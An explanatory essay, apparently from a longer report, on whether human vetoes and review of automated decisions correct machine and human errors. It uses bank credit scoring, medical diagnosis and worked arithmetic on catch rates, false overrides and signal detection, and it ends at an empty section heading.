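# Human veto and oversight of automated decisions: does it correct the failures of machines and of people?

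## What a human veto is and which failures it is meant to correct

A human veto is a person's power to stop an automated decision before it takes effect. Banks, hospitals, courts, welfare offices and software firms give someone this power over at least some of their machines. They usually expect the machine to handle the volume of decisions and the person to catch its mistakes. The most common names for this practice are "human oversight" and "human in the loop", but people use these terms loosely.

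A woman applies for a credit card. The bank's scoring system awards points for factors such as her payment record, her debts and the time she has spent in her job. Her total falls below the cut-off for lending. Many banks would send the refusal automatically, but this one passes the file to a loan officer for sign-off. The officer is the *reviewer*, which here means anyone who may approve, stop or replace the machine's output. If he holds back the refusal, he has used a *veto*. If he then grants her the card, he has made an *override*, which replaces the machine's decision with his own.

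Bankers call any decision that departs from an applicant's credit score an "override" and sort overrides by direction. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), a handbook for US bank examiners, defines a low-side override as approving an applicant whose score was too low and a high-side override as declining one whose score was high enough. The manual's text dates from March 2007.

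The officer might depart from the score because he knows that her missed payments date from a long hospital stay and that she is back at work. This is *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the reviewer has and the machine lacks, and it is the best reason for having him there. But if he signs the refusal, nobody will learn whether she would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, and it makes both the machine and the officer hard to evaluate. Lenders try to make up for the missing outcomes by estimating how refused applicants would have behaved with a loan because, as FDIC (2024) notes in the manual's chapter on scoring, lending to them just to find out would cost too much.

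### Four arrangements

Sign-off is one of four common ways for a person to oversee a machine's decisions. They differ mainly in what happens if the person does nothing.

With **approval of every decision**, nothing happens until the reviewer acts. This is the strict sense of a human *in the loop*. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare the person to a gate, because the process produces no decision without the person's contribution. They count a mandatory sign-off as a gate even if it has become routine.

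Under **monitoring and a power to intervene**, a decision takes effect unless a human stops it. Suppose the bank sends out the day's refusals at six o'clock unless the officer pulls one. He is now *on the loop*, and Baum and Laux compare him to a switch, able to redirect a process that runs without him. An older scale of automation puts the two arrangements on adjacent levels. On one, the computer acts if the human approves, and on the next, it allows a limited time for a veto and then acts. Baum and Laux argue that this small step is a change in kind. They seem right, because a lazy reviewer whose approval is required must at least click "approve", which leaves a trace with his name on it. When he only has to step in to stop a decision, an afternoon of inattention looks the same as one in which every decision was fine.

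Users of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, also tend to end up monitoring them. An agent can pause for approval before every command, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes too far in treating approval of each action as inherently impossible. But when there are hundreds of commands, approving them soon uses up the time that the agent was supposed to save.

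**Review on appeal** happens after a decision, at the request of the person affected. The refusal has already taken effect, so the reviewer can override it but not veto it. Under the EU consumer credit directive, in the text published by the Council of the EU, refused borrowers may ask for an explanation, put their own view and request a review. They have been able to do so in France since 20 November 2026, according to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026). Appeals reveal only the mistakes that someone objects to and knows how to contest, so they are unlikely to reveal loans approved for people who cannot repay them.

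The last arrangement is **machine advice to a human decider**. For example, a judge sees a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, then decides the case. Baum and Laux would also put this judge in the loop, because no ruling is made without a judge. The judge starts from the case and treats the score as one factor, whereas the loan officer in the sign-off arrangement starts from a finished refusal and looks for a reason to change it.

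Economists distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what gets decided. A judge who always follows an automated score has formal authority but no longer has real authority. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, argues that a process is in effect automated if people accept its output mainly because a machine produced it, even if a person signs the decision. The EDPS therefore wants organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were running on its own.

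One person can occupy several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to object. A person can control the emergency braking only by setting its sensitivity beforehand. So the question "is there a human in the loop?" can be answered only for a particular decision, not for a whole system.

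### What the reviewer is there to catch

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer's work includes detecting inaccurate outputs, recognising failures, spotting malicious manipulation and judging fairness. These tasks address four kinds of machine failure, which call for rather different skills.

Ordinary errors can come from bad data. If a credit report lists a stranger's default, the applicant's score will be wrong. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives a cautionary example from Michigan, where the unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. The system flagged people, sent them questionnaires that often went unread and, when no answer came, started taking money from their wages and tax refunds. No employee looked at the cases during this process, and most of the accusations were false. After a class action,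 the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud.

The usual argument for human review is that machines handle unfamiliar cases worse than people do. Training data contain many common situations and few rare ones, and a model can fail badly when a case differs even slightly from those it was built for. The FDIC suggests that scorecards are already out of date when a bank starts using them, because they rest on long stretches of old data. A scorecard built in good years may misjudge borrowers in a recession, when people short of cash pay their secured debts first and their credit cards last. Sometimes only a person on the spot can know what makes a case unusual. Crootof and colleagues imagine a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The doctor knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse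 one, but the system was never given that information.

Bias differs from error because a biased prediction can be statistically accurate. If past lending or policing treated one group worse, a model may learn that pattern and repeat it, often by using a stand-in for group membership such as a postcode. The reviewer may then find no incorrect data in the file and has to judge what is fair.

A human veto is also meant to correct failures caused by manipulation and attack. Crootof and colleagues note that people can poison, hack or game an algorithm. Poisoning means corrupting the data the machine learns from. An *adversarial input* is data that someone alters on purpose to make the machine decide wrongly, such as a payslip doctored to pass an automated income check. Ordinary errors happen by accident and nobody hides them, whereas an attacker looks for an error that benefits them and has every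 reason to make it look normal to the reviewer as well.

Correcting mistakes is not the only reason to employ a reviewer. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for the human in the loop, including giving reasons to the people affected, protecting their dignity, taking the blame, slowing the process down and preserving a job. Some of these roles may justify keeping a reviewer who improves no decisions, but they are not evidence that he improves any. In public debate, people tend to confuse the two claims.

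### What the machine was there to fix

The bank bought a scoring system because loan officers have failings too, at least as many as the system has.

*Noise* is variation in judgements that should agree. Two officers may read the same file, and one lends while the other doesn't. The same officer may also be strict on Monday and generous on Friday, for no reason found in the applications. Prejudice consistently disadvantages applicants of a certain race, age or accent, and the officer may be unaware of it. Fatigue also affects judgement, and Crootof and colleagues add boredom, hunger and illness. People also overreact to striking or recent events, which psychologists call salience and recency effects. An officer who has just seen a restaurant loan go bad will scrutinise the next restaurant owner, although one default is almost no evidence that the next borrower will default.

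A scoring formula has none of these troubles in the same form. It can certainly be prejudiced, having learned from prejudiced records, but it is prejudiced in the same way every time, which at least makes the fault possible to measure. Given the same inputs it produces the same score at nine in the morning and at five in the afternoon. (Language models, which usually have some randomness built into their answers, are less dependable here.)

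The officer can help the woman with the hospital stay only because the bank lets him act on something outside the score. That same permission lets him act on a hunch, a bad mood or a dislike. An article on BankersOnline, a trade site for bankers, describes a loan officer who knows, or feels he knows, a 37-year-old white male applicant and overrides the system's refusal. He might not do the same for a 64-year-old Hispanic woman with an identical score. He need not mean any harm, since he is using what he takes to be private information, but he has more of it about people like himself.

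The bank can try to let in good reasons for a veto and keep out bad ones by requiring written grounds or accepting only certain kinds of document. But the closer these rules come to settling the outcome, the less the officer's judgement adds, and a rule that settles it completely could go straight into the scoring system. That leaves the human veto with the judgements nobody has managed to write down. Outsiders find it hard to tell insight from prejudice in these judgements, so a veto can correct the machine's failures only by letting some human ones back in.

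How much of a loan officer's personal judgement returns depends on which overrides the bank allows and how many officers make. An officer who may only make low-side overrides, which approve applicants who score below the cut-off, cannot refuse people he dislikes who passed, but he can still choose which of the others to approve. The FDIC tells examiners to expect overrides only "with considerable caution" where the score is predicting losses well, and regards a high volume of them as equivalent to having no cut-off score. A bank with that many overrides is lending on its officers' judgement while still paying for a scoring system.

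Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the assumption that putting a person and a machine together yields the strengths of both. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", the first of which dates from 1951. The lists are not wrong, but the combination can just as easily yield human slowness and machine rigidity. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) report a related complaint from critics of oversight, that the people whose imperfections the system was meant to overcome end up supervising it.

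### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Even a fair-minded, well-rested officer has to decide how far to believe the score, and he can get this wrong in both directions.

*Automation bias* means giving machine output more weight than it deserves, and so accepting its errors. For example, the officer signs the refusal even though the payslip in front of him shows that the system dropped a zero from the applicant's income. Sterz and colleagues adopt an older definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they rely on it instead of examining the file.

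*Algorithm aversion* means giving machine output less weight than it deserves, which leads people to reject good advice. For example, a loan officer might approve an applicant with a long string of defaults because the system's output on someone else embarrassed him last month. *Human supervision, hybrid decisions* (Barot, 2024), written for the French data protection authority's innovation laboratory, uses "aversion bias" to mean rejecting a system's suggestions on principle.

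Both definitions depend on whether the machine's output is correct, so the two faults are difficult to diagnose from behaviour alone. An officer who agrees with the machine 99 times in 100 may not be checking its output, or the machine may be very good. Correcting one fault also affects the other. If a manager tells staff to be more sceptical of the score without telling them which scores to doubt, they will sign fewer wrong refusals but overturn more right ones.

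### When review counts as effective

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they hold that a reviewer is effective if and only if four conditions are met.

- **Power.** The reviewer must be able to change what happens ("causal power"). A factory robot may need a stop button; for a tool that ranks university applicants, the right to disregard the ranking may be enough. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an office where the reviewer's objections go nowhere.
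- **Information.** He must know enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and what would put it right ("epistemic access"). The loan officer needs the file as well as the score. His knowledge may have gaps, so long as it suffices for the job.
- **Ability.** He must be in a state to choose an action and carry it through ("self-control"). Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
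- **Motive.** He must want to reduce the risk ("fitting intentions"). An officer whose bonus depends on clearing files quickly has a reason not to look, and a bigot with a veto has a reason to misuse it.

Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues also require the first three for moral responsibility. On their account, a reviewer who had no real means of stopping a bad decision is therefore not morally responsible for it.

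Human review can exist formally and still fail in practice. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff did have the power, according to the EDPS, but management wanted volume. Baum and Laux conclude more generally that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but is not overseeing anything.

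The EDPS adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with agency, meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. Freedom from pressure is worth having, but it nearly repeats the power condition, and without self-control the list no longer covers reviewers who are tired or inattentive.

The information condition raises a more serious difficulty. It requires the reviewer to know which of the machine's outputs are wrong, which is hard when the machine is usually better than the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by whether it makes harms rarer and less severe, and they rank what it can achieve by how demanding it is. At the least demanding level, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next level, the person finds individual errors and decides whether to override them. At the most demanding level, the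 person intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone well enough that the pair does better than either would alone, which researchers call *complementarity*.

Judging the loan officer that way requires both his *catch rate*, the share of the machine's wrong outputs that he overturns, and his *false override rate*, the share of its right outputs that he overturns. An officer who reversed every refusal would catch every wrongful one, but he would be no use to the bank because he would also approve every applicant the machine was right to refuse.

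## When an override raises accuracy: the arithmetic

Suppose the bank's system sorts 1,000 applicants into those who will repay and those who won't, and the loan officer reviews every answer. The machine's accuracy *a*, the share of its answers that are right, is 0.90, so it gets 900 applicants right and 100 wrong. The officer's catch rate *h* is 0.5 and his false override rate *f* is 0.05, so he overturns 50 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones. Because a yes-or-no question has only one other answer, the 50 become right and the 45 become wrong. The bank ends up with 905 right decisions, so review has raised accuracy from 90% to 90.5%.

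The right decisions after review are the machine's right answers that the officer leaves alone, plus its wrong answers that he overturns:

*accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h*

This is larger than *a* when (1 − *a*)*h* is larger than *af*, or in other words when

*h/f > a/(1 − a)*

The right-hand side is the odds that the machine is correct, which are 9 to 1 at 90% accuracy. The officer's ratio is 0.5 to 0.05, or 10. This is just above 9, so his overrides raise accuracy slightly.

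Now the bank buys a better system, one that is right 98% of the time, and the officer works as before. He catches 10 of its 20 errors and overturns 49 of its 980 right answers. That leaves 941 right decisions, or 94.1%, compared with 98% without him. The required ratio has risen from 9 to 49, and his is still 10. His overrides lower accuracy whenever the system is right more than about 91% of the time. Even an officer who caught every error of the new system would have to overturn fewer than about 2% of its right answers to raise accuracy.

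A manager comparing this year with last year could easily miss this, because the bank's decisions improved from 90.5% right to 94.1% right after the purchase. Review helps only if the final decisions are more accurate than the machine's alone, which for yes-or-no decisions means that more than half of the overrides are correct. The officer's overrides met that test with the old system, when 50 of 95 were correct, but not with the new one, when 10 of 59 were.

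Doctors' overrides can also lower accuracy. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year medical students, classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's recommendation. While the AI was right on 90% of recordings, the physicians' final answers were right on about 81%. By the formula, they must have overturned between 10% and 21% of its right answers, depending on how many of its errors they caught. The experimenters then made the AI steadily worse, until every recommendation was wrong. With *a* at zero, accuracy after review equals the catch rate, which was 58%. The same physicians therefore lowered accuracy when the AI was usually right and raised it substantially when the AI was always wrong, although in the second case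 they still did worse than physicians working unaided.

### Wrong replacements, unequal harms and the cost of looking

Many decisions have more than two possible answers. If the system sorts applicants into five risk bands, the officer may see that a band is wrong and then pick another wrong one. Let *r* be the share of caught errors that he replaces with the right answer. Accuracy after review becomes *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*hr*. With the old system and *r* at 0.8, the officer repairs 40 errors but still changes 45 right answers to wrong ones, so his review lowers accuracy to 89.5%, whereas with two options it raised accuracy slightly. An officer who can only veto cannot put a file in the wrong band, but somebody still has to choose a band for the files he holds back.

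When the decision is a numerical score, a reviewer may also correct only part of the error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. In one version, the work deserved an 8 and came with a list of which answers were correct. The teachers' revised marks were still off by about one and a half points on average, half the original error.

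Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad, and they rarely are. Let *L* be the loss when a machine error stands, *K* the loss when the reviewer overturns a right answer, and *c* the cost of a review. Going back to two options, review pays if

*(1 − a)hL − afK > c*

Suppose the new system recommends approving 1,000 loans, 980 of which are sound. A bad loan costs the bank €6,000, and turning away a good customer costs it €600. The officer stops 10 bad loans, which saves €60,000, and turns away 49 good customers, which costs €29,400. The bank gains €30,600, not counting any losses to the customers turned away. Review is therefore worthwhile for the bank if it costs less than €30.60 a file, even though it lowers accuracy.

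*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets out a simpler rule for software that reads fields from financial documents. A person should check a field only if the chance that the software read it correctly is below 1 − *r*<sub>H</sub> − *c/L*, where *r*<sub>H</sub> is the chance of an error remaining after the check, *c* is the cost of a check and *L* is the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs €100, a check costs €2 and 3% of checked fields still contain errors, people should check every field with less than a 95% chance of being right. If a mistake costs only €10, the cut-off falls to 77%. So no single cut-off suits every field in a *deferral rule*, a rule that sends some cases to a person and lets the machine decide the rest. The formula is limited because it treats the error rate after review as fixed, although a reviewer who overturns right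 answers leaves more errors on easy fields than one who doesn't.

### Errors that people and machines share

The arithmetic so far doesn't limit the catch rate, but in practice a reviewer will struggle to catch an error that he would have made himself. If the payslip is a good forgery, it may fool the officer as well as the software.

People and machines often make the same mistakes, though how often varies. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares panels of three people with language models on test items in areas such as deceptive alignment and bias. The panels were right on 62.5% of items and the AI on 65.3%. People were right and the model, Claude Sonnet, was wrong on 12.7% of all items, which is a little over a third of the model's errors. A reviewer who knew only what the panels knew could not have had a catch rate much above a third. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity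 Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found less room for correction, with people right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Combining the two raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI's confidence was much the same on its right and wrong answers, so it was little help in deciding which answers a person should check.

Some cases are hard for both people and AI. In breast screening, for example, lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI (*Complementary Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The same pattern appears in the ten datasets that Berger, Analytis and colleagues pooled in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which cover tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI was wrong and one person working without its advice was right, a second person, also without the advice, still gave the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time.

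In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people and language models tend to err in the same direction, and that prompting the models to think differently mostly did not change this. A second AI may be no better than a person as a check on the first. In the test on AI safety items, the two models' errors correlated at 0.60 with each other and at about 0.41 with people's.

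Shared errors are also the hardest to discover afterwards, because the person and the machine give the same answer and nobody reopens the file. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* therefore proposes an audit that counts how often clinicians and an AI fail on the same cases. A hospital can run this audit only where it can independently establish the right diagnosis.

### How a weaker reviewer can help

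In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay on the psychology of oversight, imagines a diagnostic system called DocBot that is right 90% of the time, supervised by doctors who are right 80% of the time. It asks how often such doctors could tell DocBot's right answers from its wrong ones. This question has an answer, or at least a range of possible answers.

Suppose the diagnosis is yes or no and the doctors' errors are independent of DocBot's. In 1,000 cases, the doctors will disagree with DocBot 260 times. DocBot will be right in 180 of these and the doctors in 80. If the doctors always go with their own view, they gain 80 right answers and lose 180, and accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

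The final accuracy is 80%, the same as the reviewer's own, because a reviewer who always substitutes his own answer makes exactly the decisions he would have made alone. This holds however much his errors overlap with the machine's and however many options there are. If he is less accurate than the machine, substitution always lowers accuracy.

Suppose the doctors overrule DocBot only when they feel sure, and that they feel sure more often when they are right. They overrule it in half of the 80 disagreements where they are right and a tenth of the 180 where they are wrong. This gains 40 right answers and loses 18, which raises accuracy to 92.2%, even though the doctors are still worse at diagnosis than DocBot. Their catch rate is 0.4 and their false override rate is 0.02, so the ratio is 20, above the 9 they need.

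Private information, like confidence, can make overrides more accurate. A hospital clerk who cannot read X-rays may still notice that an image shows the left wrist of a patient who fell on the right wrist. If she intervenes only in cases like that, she will catch very few of the machine's errors but will almost never overturn a right answer, so the hospital benefits from her oversight.

Real reviewers seem to fall between substitution and this sort of restraint. In Berger and colleagues' datasets the AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted them, people who were wrong switched to its answer only 34% of the time, and people who were right kept their own 80% of the time. Together with how often each kind of disagreement arose, these averages imply a catch rate of roughly 0.45 and a false override rate of roughly 0.18. The ratio of the two is 2.5, below the 3.3 needed to improve on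 an AI that accurate, so on average people would have done better to accept its answer every time. This is a rough calculation over very different tasks, and in some of the datasets people with advice did beat the AI.

### Telling right from wrong, and deciding when to step in

An officer who overrides half of the machine's errors may be poor at recognising them, or he may recognise most of them but be reluctant to act. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint sights and sounds, separates these two possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to oversight, with the machine's errors as the signal. A reviewer's *sensitivity* is how well he can detect errors, and his *response bias* is how readily he reports an error given the evidence he perceives.

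The officer feels some degree of suspicion about each file and overturns the output when that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap, since an honest applicant can have an odd payslip. Lowering the threshold therefore raises both *h* and *f*, and only better evidence or more skill will raise *h* alone. Gaube and colleagues divide the task of telling wrong outputs from correct ones into three parts: the relevant clues have to be available, the reviewer has to notice them, and he has to interpret them correctly.

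The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* ("d-prime"), the distance between the average suspicion for wrong and for right outputs:

*d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)*

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. For the loan officer, *d′* is about 1.64. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for the best threshold. If all mistakes are equally bad, the officer should overturn an output only when what he sees is at least *a*/(1 − *a*) times as likely with a wrong output as with a right one. These are the odds from the basic condition, 9 for the old system and 49 for the new one. His overrides raise accuracy only if they beat those odds on average, and to raise it as much as possible he has to refuse every override that falls short of them.

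The table shows what happens if he keeps the same sensitivity but moves to the best threshold, assuming that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong outputs.

| Machine accuracy | Officer's threshold | Catch rate | False override rate | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | As before | 50% | 5% | 90.5% |
| 90% | Best | 30% | 1.5% | 91.6% |
| 98% | As before | 50% | 5% | 94.1% |
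| 98% | Best | 6% | 0.07% | 98.05% |

A reviewer with any skill can avoid doing harm by overriding rarely enough. With the new system, however, that means letting 94% of its errors through to gain one extra right decision in about 2,000 files. Few banks would pay an officer for so small a gain. The case for review is stronger where missed errors are especially harmful. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false override, the best threshold falls from 49 to 4.9.

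The right remedy depends on why a reviewer loses accuracy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from following advice too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to recognize which cases call for following it. Berger and colleagues' datasets contain both kinds. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine and were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have gained by accepting its answers more often. In another, people classified book reviews as positive or negative with 88% accuracy against the AI's 84%. They already followed the AI about as often as they should have, so they could have improved much only by getting better at spotting its errors.

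Langer and colleagues extend this to unfair outputs, but someone has to choose a standard of fairness first. Errors are undefined without one, so *h* and *f* have no values.

People also shift their thresholds without being asked. In experiments where people search images for a target, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, most of them with targets in 2 to 5% of images in the rare condition. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity. Rarity alone can raise miss rates from 10% to between 30 and 40%, and professional screeners and radiologists showed no clear advantage over novices. Small studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the average may be somewhat inflated, and searching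 an image differs from checking a machine's answer.

If the aim is accuracy, a reviewer *should* become more reluctant to override as errors become rarer, as the table shows, so this reluctance need not be carelessness. It is a problem when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as with a gun in a suitcase, and the screener's threshold for raising an alarm still rises. Adding reviewers won't necessarily fix this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that pooling more people's judgements reduced misses in almost every condition. The exception was one where targets were rare and individuals already missed over half of them, so a majority vote would usually miss them too.

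People can also fail to adjust their thresholds when they should. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI went from mostly right to entirely wrong within 40 recordings. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that it had become less reliable.

### What to record

Organisations often report the share of a machine's decisions that their staff overturn. This override rate equals *af* + (1 − *a*)*h*, which counts good and bad overrides together. With the old system, the loan officer overturns 9.5% of outputs and accuracy ends at 90.5%. An officer who caught 95 of the 100 errors and overturned no correct outputs would have the same override rate, but accuracy would be 99.5%. If an officer overturned 9.5% of outputs at random, accuracy would be about 82%.

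To learn whether review helps, the bank only has to establish the right answer in the cases the officer overturned, because he leaves the others unchanged. It can then subtract the bad overrides from the good ones. To estimate *h* and *f*, the bank also needs to know how many errors he let through, which requires a large random sample of the outputs he accepted. With the new system, only about 10 of the 941 accepted outputs are wrong, so an auditor who checked 100 of them would expect to find one error.

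For every case in the audit, the bank should therefore keep the machine's original output, the officer's final decision and the right answer, preferably as judged by someone who doesn't know which answer came from the machine. It should also record the kind of error, because a single catch rate can hide large differences between kinds. Goulas and colleagues told some teachers that a wrong mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. When the mark was too harsh, the gap between the teachers' own mark and the fair one was 22% larger among those who believed the wrong mark came from an AI. When it was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

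If the bank also wants to know whether the officer relies on the machine, it has to ask him for his answer before he sees the output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first judgement and the AI's advice match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or would have decided the same way without it.

Because errors are rare, managers sometimes plant them. Airport scanners in many countries insert pictures of guns and explosives into the images of real luggage, then tell the screener that the picture was a test. This gives a direct estimate of the catch rate. Planting errors may also raise that rate. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that students detected more of the real targets in a letter-search task when the researchers added extra targets and gave feedback on them.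 The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. The estimate depends on this too, since planted payslips with a missing zero reveal little about how well the officer spots a forgery. Estimates from small samples also need correcting. If he catches all four planted errors, a common correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, which gives an estimated catch rate of 90% instead of 100%.

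Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, warn against tracking the catch rate by itself. It can fall because a reviewer has become worse at recognising errors or more reluctant to act. The false override rate distinguishes the two causes, since it rises in the first case and falls in the second. If it was already close to zero, however, it cannot fall much further, and the two causes look alike.

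Even a careful audit has the selective labels problem, which means the bank can count the officer's bad approvals but not the wrongful refusals he failed to catch.

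## People alone, machines alone, or both: the case for each and the average result

A bank may find that its loan officer's overrides make its scoring system less accurate. It can then try to improve the overrides, let the system decide alone, or scrap the system and go back to relying on officers. There is a serious case for each option, and researchers have compared them in more than a hundred experiments.

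### Why combine them

A person may have information that the machine lacks. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, a reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis, including on real cases from an emergency department. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), the model worked only from text, whereas clinicians also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. So a doctor who interprets written records less well than the model may still have good reason to overrule it, because she has seen the patient.

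A second opinion can also help when nobody has private information, as long as the two make different mistakes. Suppose a system predicts house prices with a typical error of €10,000, an estate agent does so with a typical error of €20,000, and their errors are unrelated. A plain average has a typical error of about €11,200, which is worse than the system's own. But giving the system four-fifths of the weight and the agent one-fifth reduces the error to about €8,900. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squares of the typical errors, here 4 to 1. If the errors are correlated, giving the agent's prediction positive weight helps only when the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, which is 0.5 in this case.

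Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, describe the gains from combining human and machine judgements as well documented when the judgements are independent and combined statistically. They consider it much less clear when gains will appear if a person sees the machine's answer and decides how much weight to give it, which is how most human review works.

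Another argument is that a person can help prevent rare disasters. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best-known evidence against combining people and machines, but it accepts that including people in radiology or bail decisions may be worthwhile if they reduce the number of rare and very serious errors, even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average.

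People are also more willing to use a system they can correct. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this in 2021 with 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, and summarise the results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students read short profiles of other people and predicted how well each had done in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers matched the two sources so that the advice on each profile was almost identical, and told the students that both were equally accurate on average. When the students had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the advice raised this by 7 percentage points.

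The students made the predictions less accurate by adjusting them. They were also less likely to adjust badly wrong advice than slightly wrong advice, and when they did adjust badly wrong advice, they tended to change it less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the students failed as an emergency brake. This counts against the argument from rare disasters, although the students had little besides a short profile with which to judge whether the advice was far off.

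Because the two sources in this experiment were equally good, the students gained nothing by choosing the model more often. Choosing it more often could matter at a bank whose officers are free to ignore the scoring system. If the system is right 90% of the time and the officers 80%, and they use it for 66% of files and accept its answers, 86.6% of all decisions will be right. Letting the officers change its answers might raise the share of files they use it for to 73%, but the bank would benefit only if their changes lowered accuracy on those files by less than about one percentage point.

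### Why let the machine decide alone

In many experiments, the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, so they could improve by accepting all its recommendations. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ask why a person should then be involved at all, unless there are legal or ethical reasons. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, though such tests cover only a small part of clinical work.

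A less accurate judge can still improve a more accurate one's estimates, as the estate agent did with predictions twice as accurate as his own. In practice, though, most people may only make the better predictions worse, because they have to decide for themselves how much weight to give each estimate and rarely know their own error rates.

Chess offers some support for both human-machine teams and machines alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and that by 2017 AI alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and AI. For some of the years in between, players who were weaker than the machine apparently still improved its play, until the machines became good enough that human help was no longer useful.

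The machine's other advantage is consistency, which makes faults easier to repair. If the bank discovers that its system misreads the income of self-employed applicants, it can correct the rule once and rerun every affected file. If forty officers each misread such incomes in their own way, the bank has to find each officer's errors separately, and those errors may change from month to month. Overrides remove part of this advantage because they bring back the inconsistency between officers.

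### Why leave decisions to people

A combined system keeps the person's knowledge of context, so the argument for people working alone has to be that the machine changes how they decide. A loan officer who has never seen a score cannot defer to it, so he has to read the file. If he refuses the loan, the applicant can ask him why, explain the missed payments and perhaps change his mind. If a score settled the matter, the officer may be able to do little more than repeat it. This advantage may be smaller than it looks, because people don't always know why they decided as they did, and language models can also give reasons and revise their answers when challenged.

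A better argument is that separate people do not all make the same mistake. Suppose a creditworthy woman applies to five banks, and the officers at each wrongly refuse 10% of such applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse her is 1 in 100,000. If all five banks use the same scoring system, and it is wrong just as often, the chance is 1 in 10. Real officers share some prejudices and see the same credit report, so their errors are not fully independent and the real difference is smaller. Still, a single system, MIDAS, made false fraud accusations across Michigan.

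This argument mainly counts against using one machine everywhere, because five systems built on different data would also make at least somewhat different mistakes.

Machines can also all stop working at once. Ezekiel Emanuel, a health policy expert at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to outperform doctors. But he told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that hospitals will still need skilled doctors who don't rely solely on AI, in case a power cut or cyberattack takes their computers offline. In a March 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, 81% of doctors said they used AI at work, for purposes such as documenting conversations with patients and finding research.

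### What 106 experiments found

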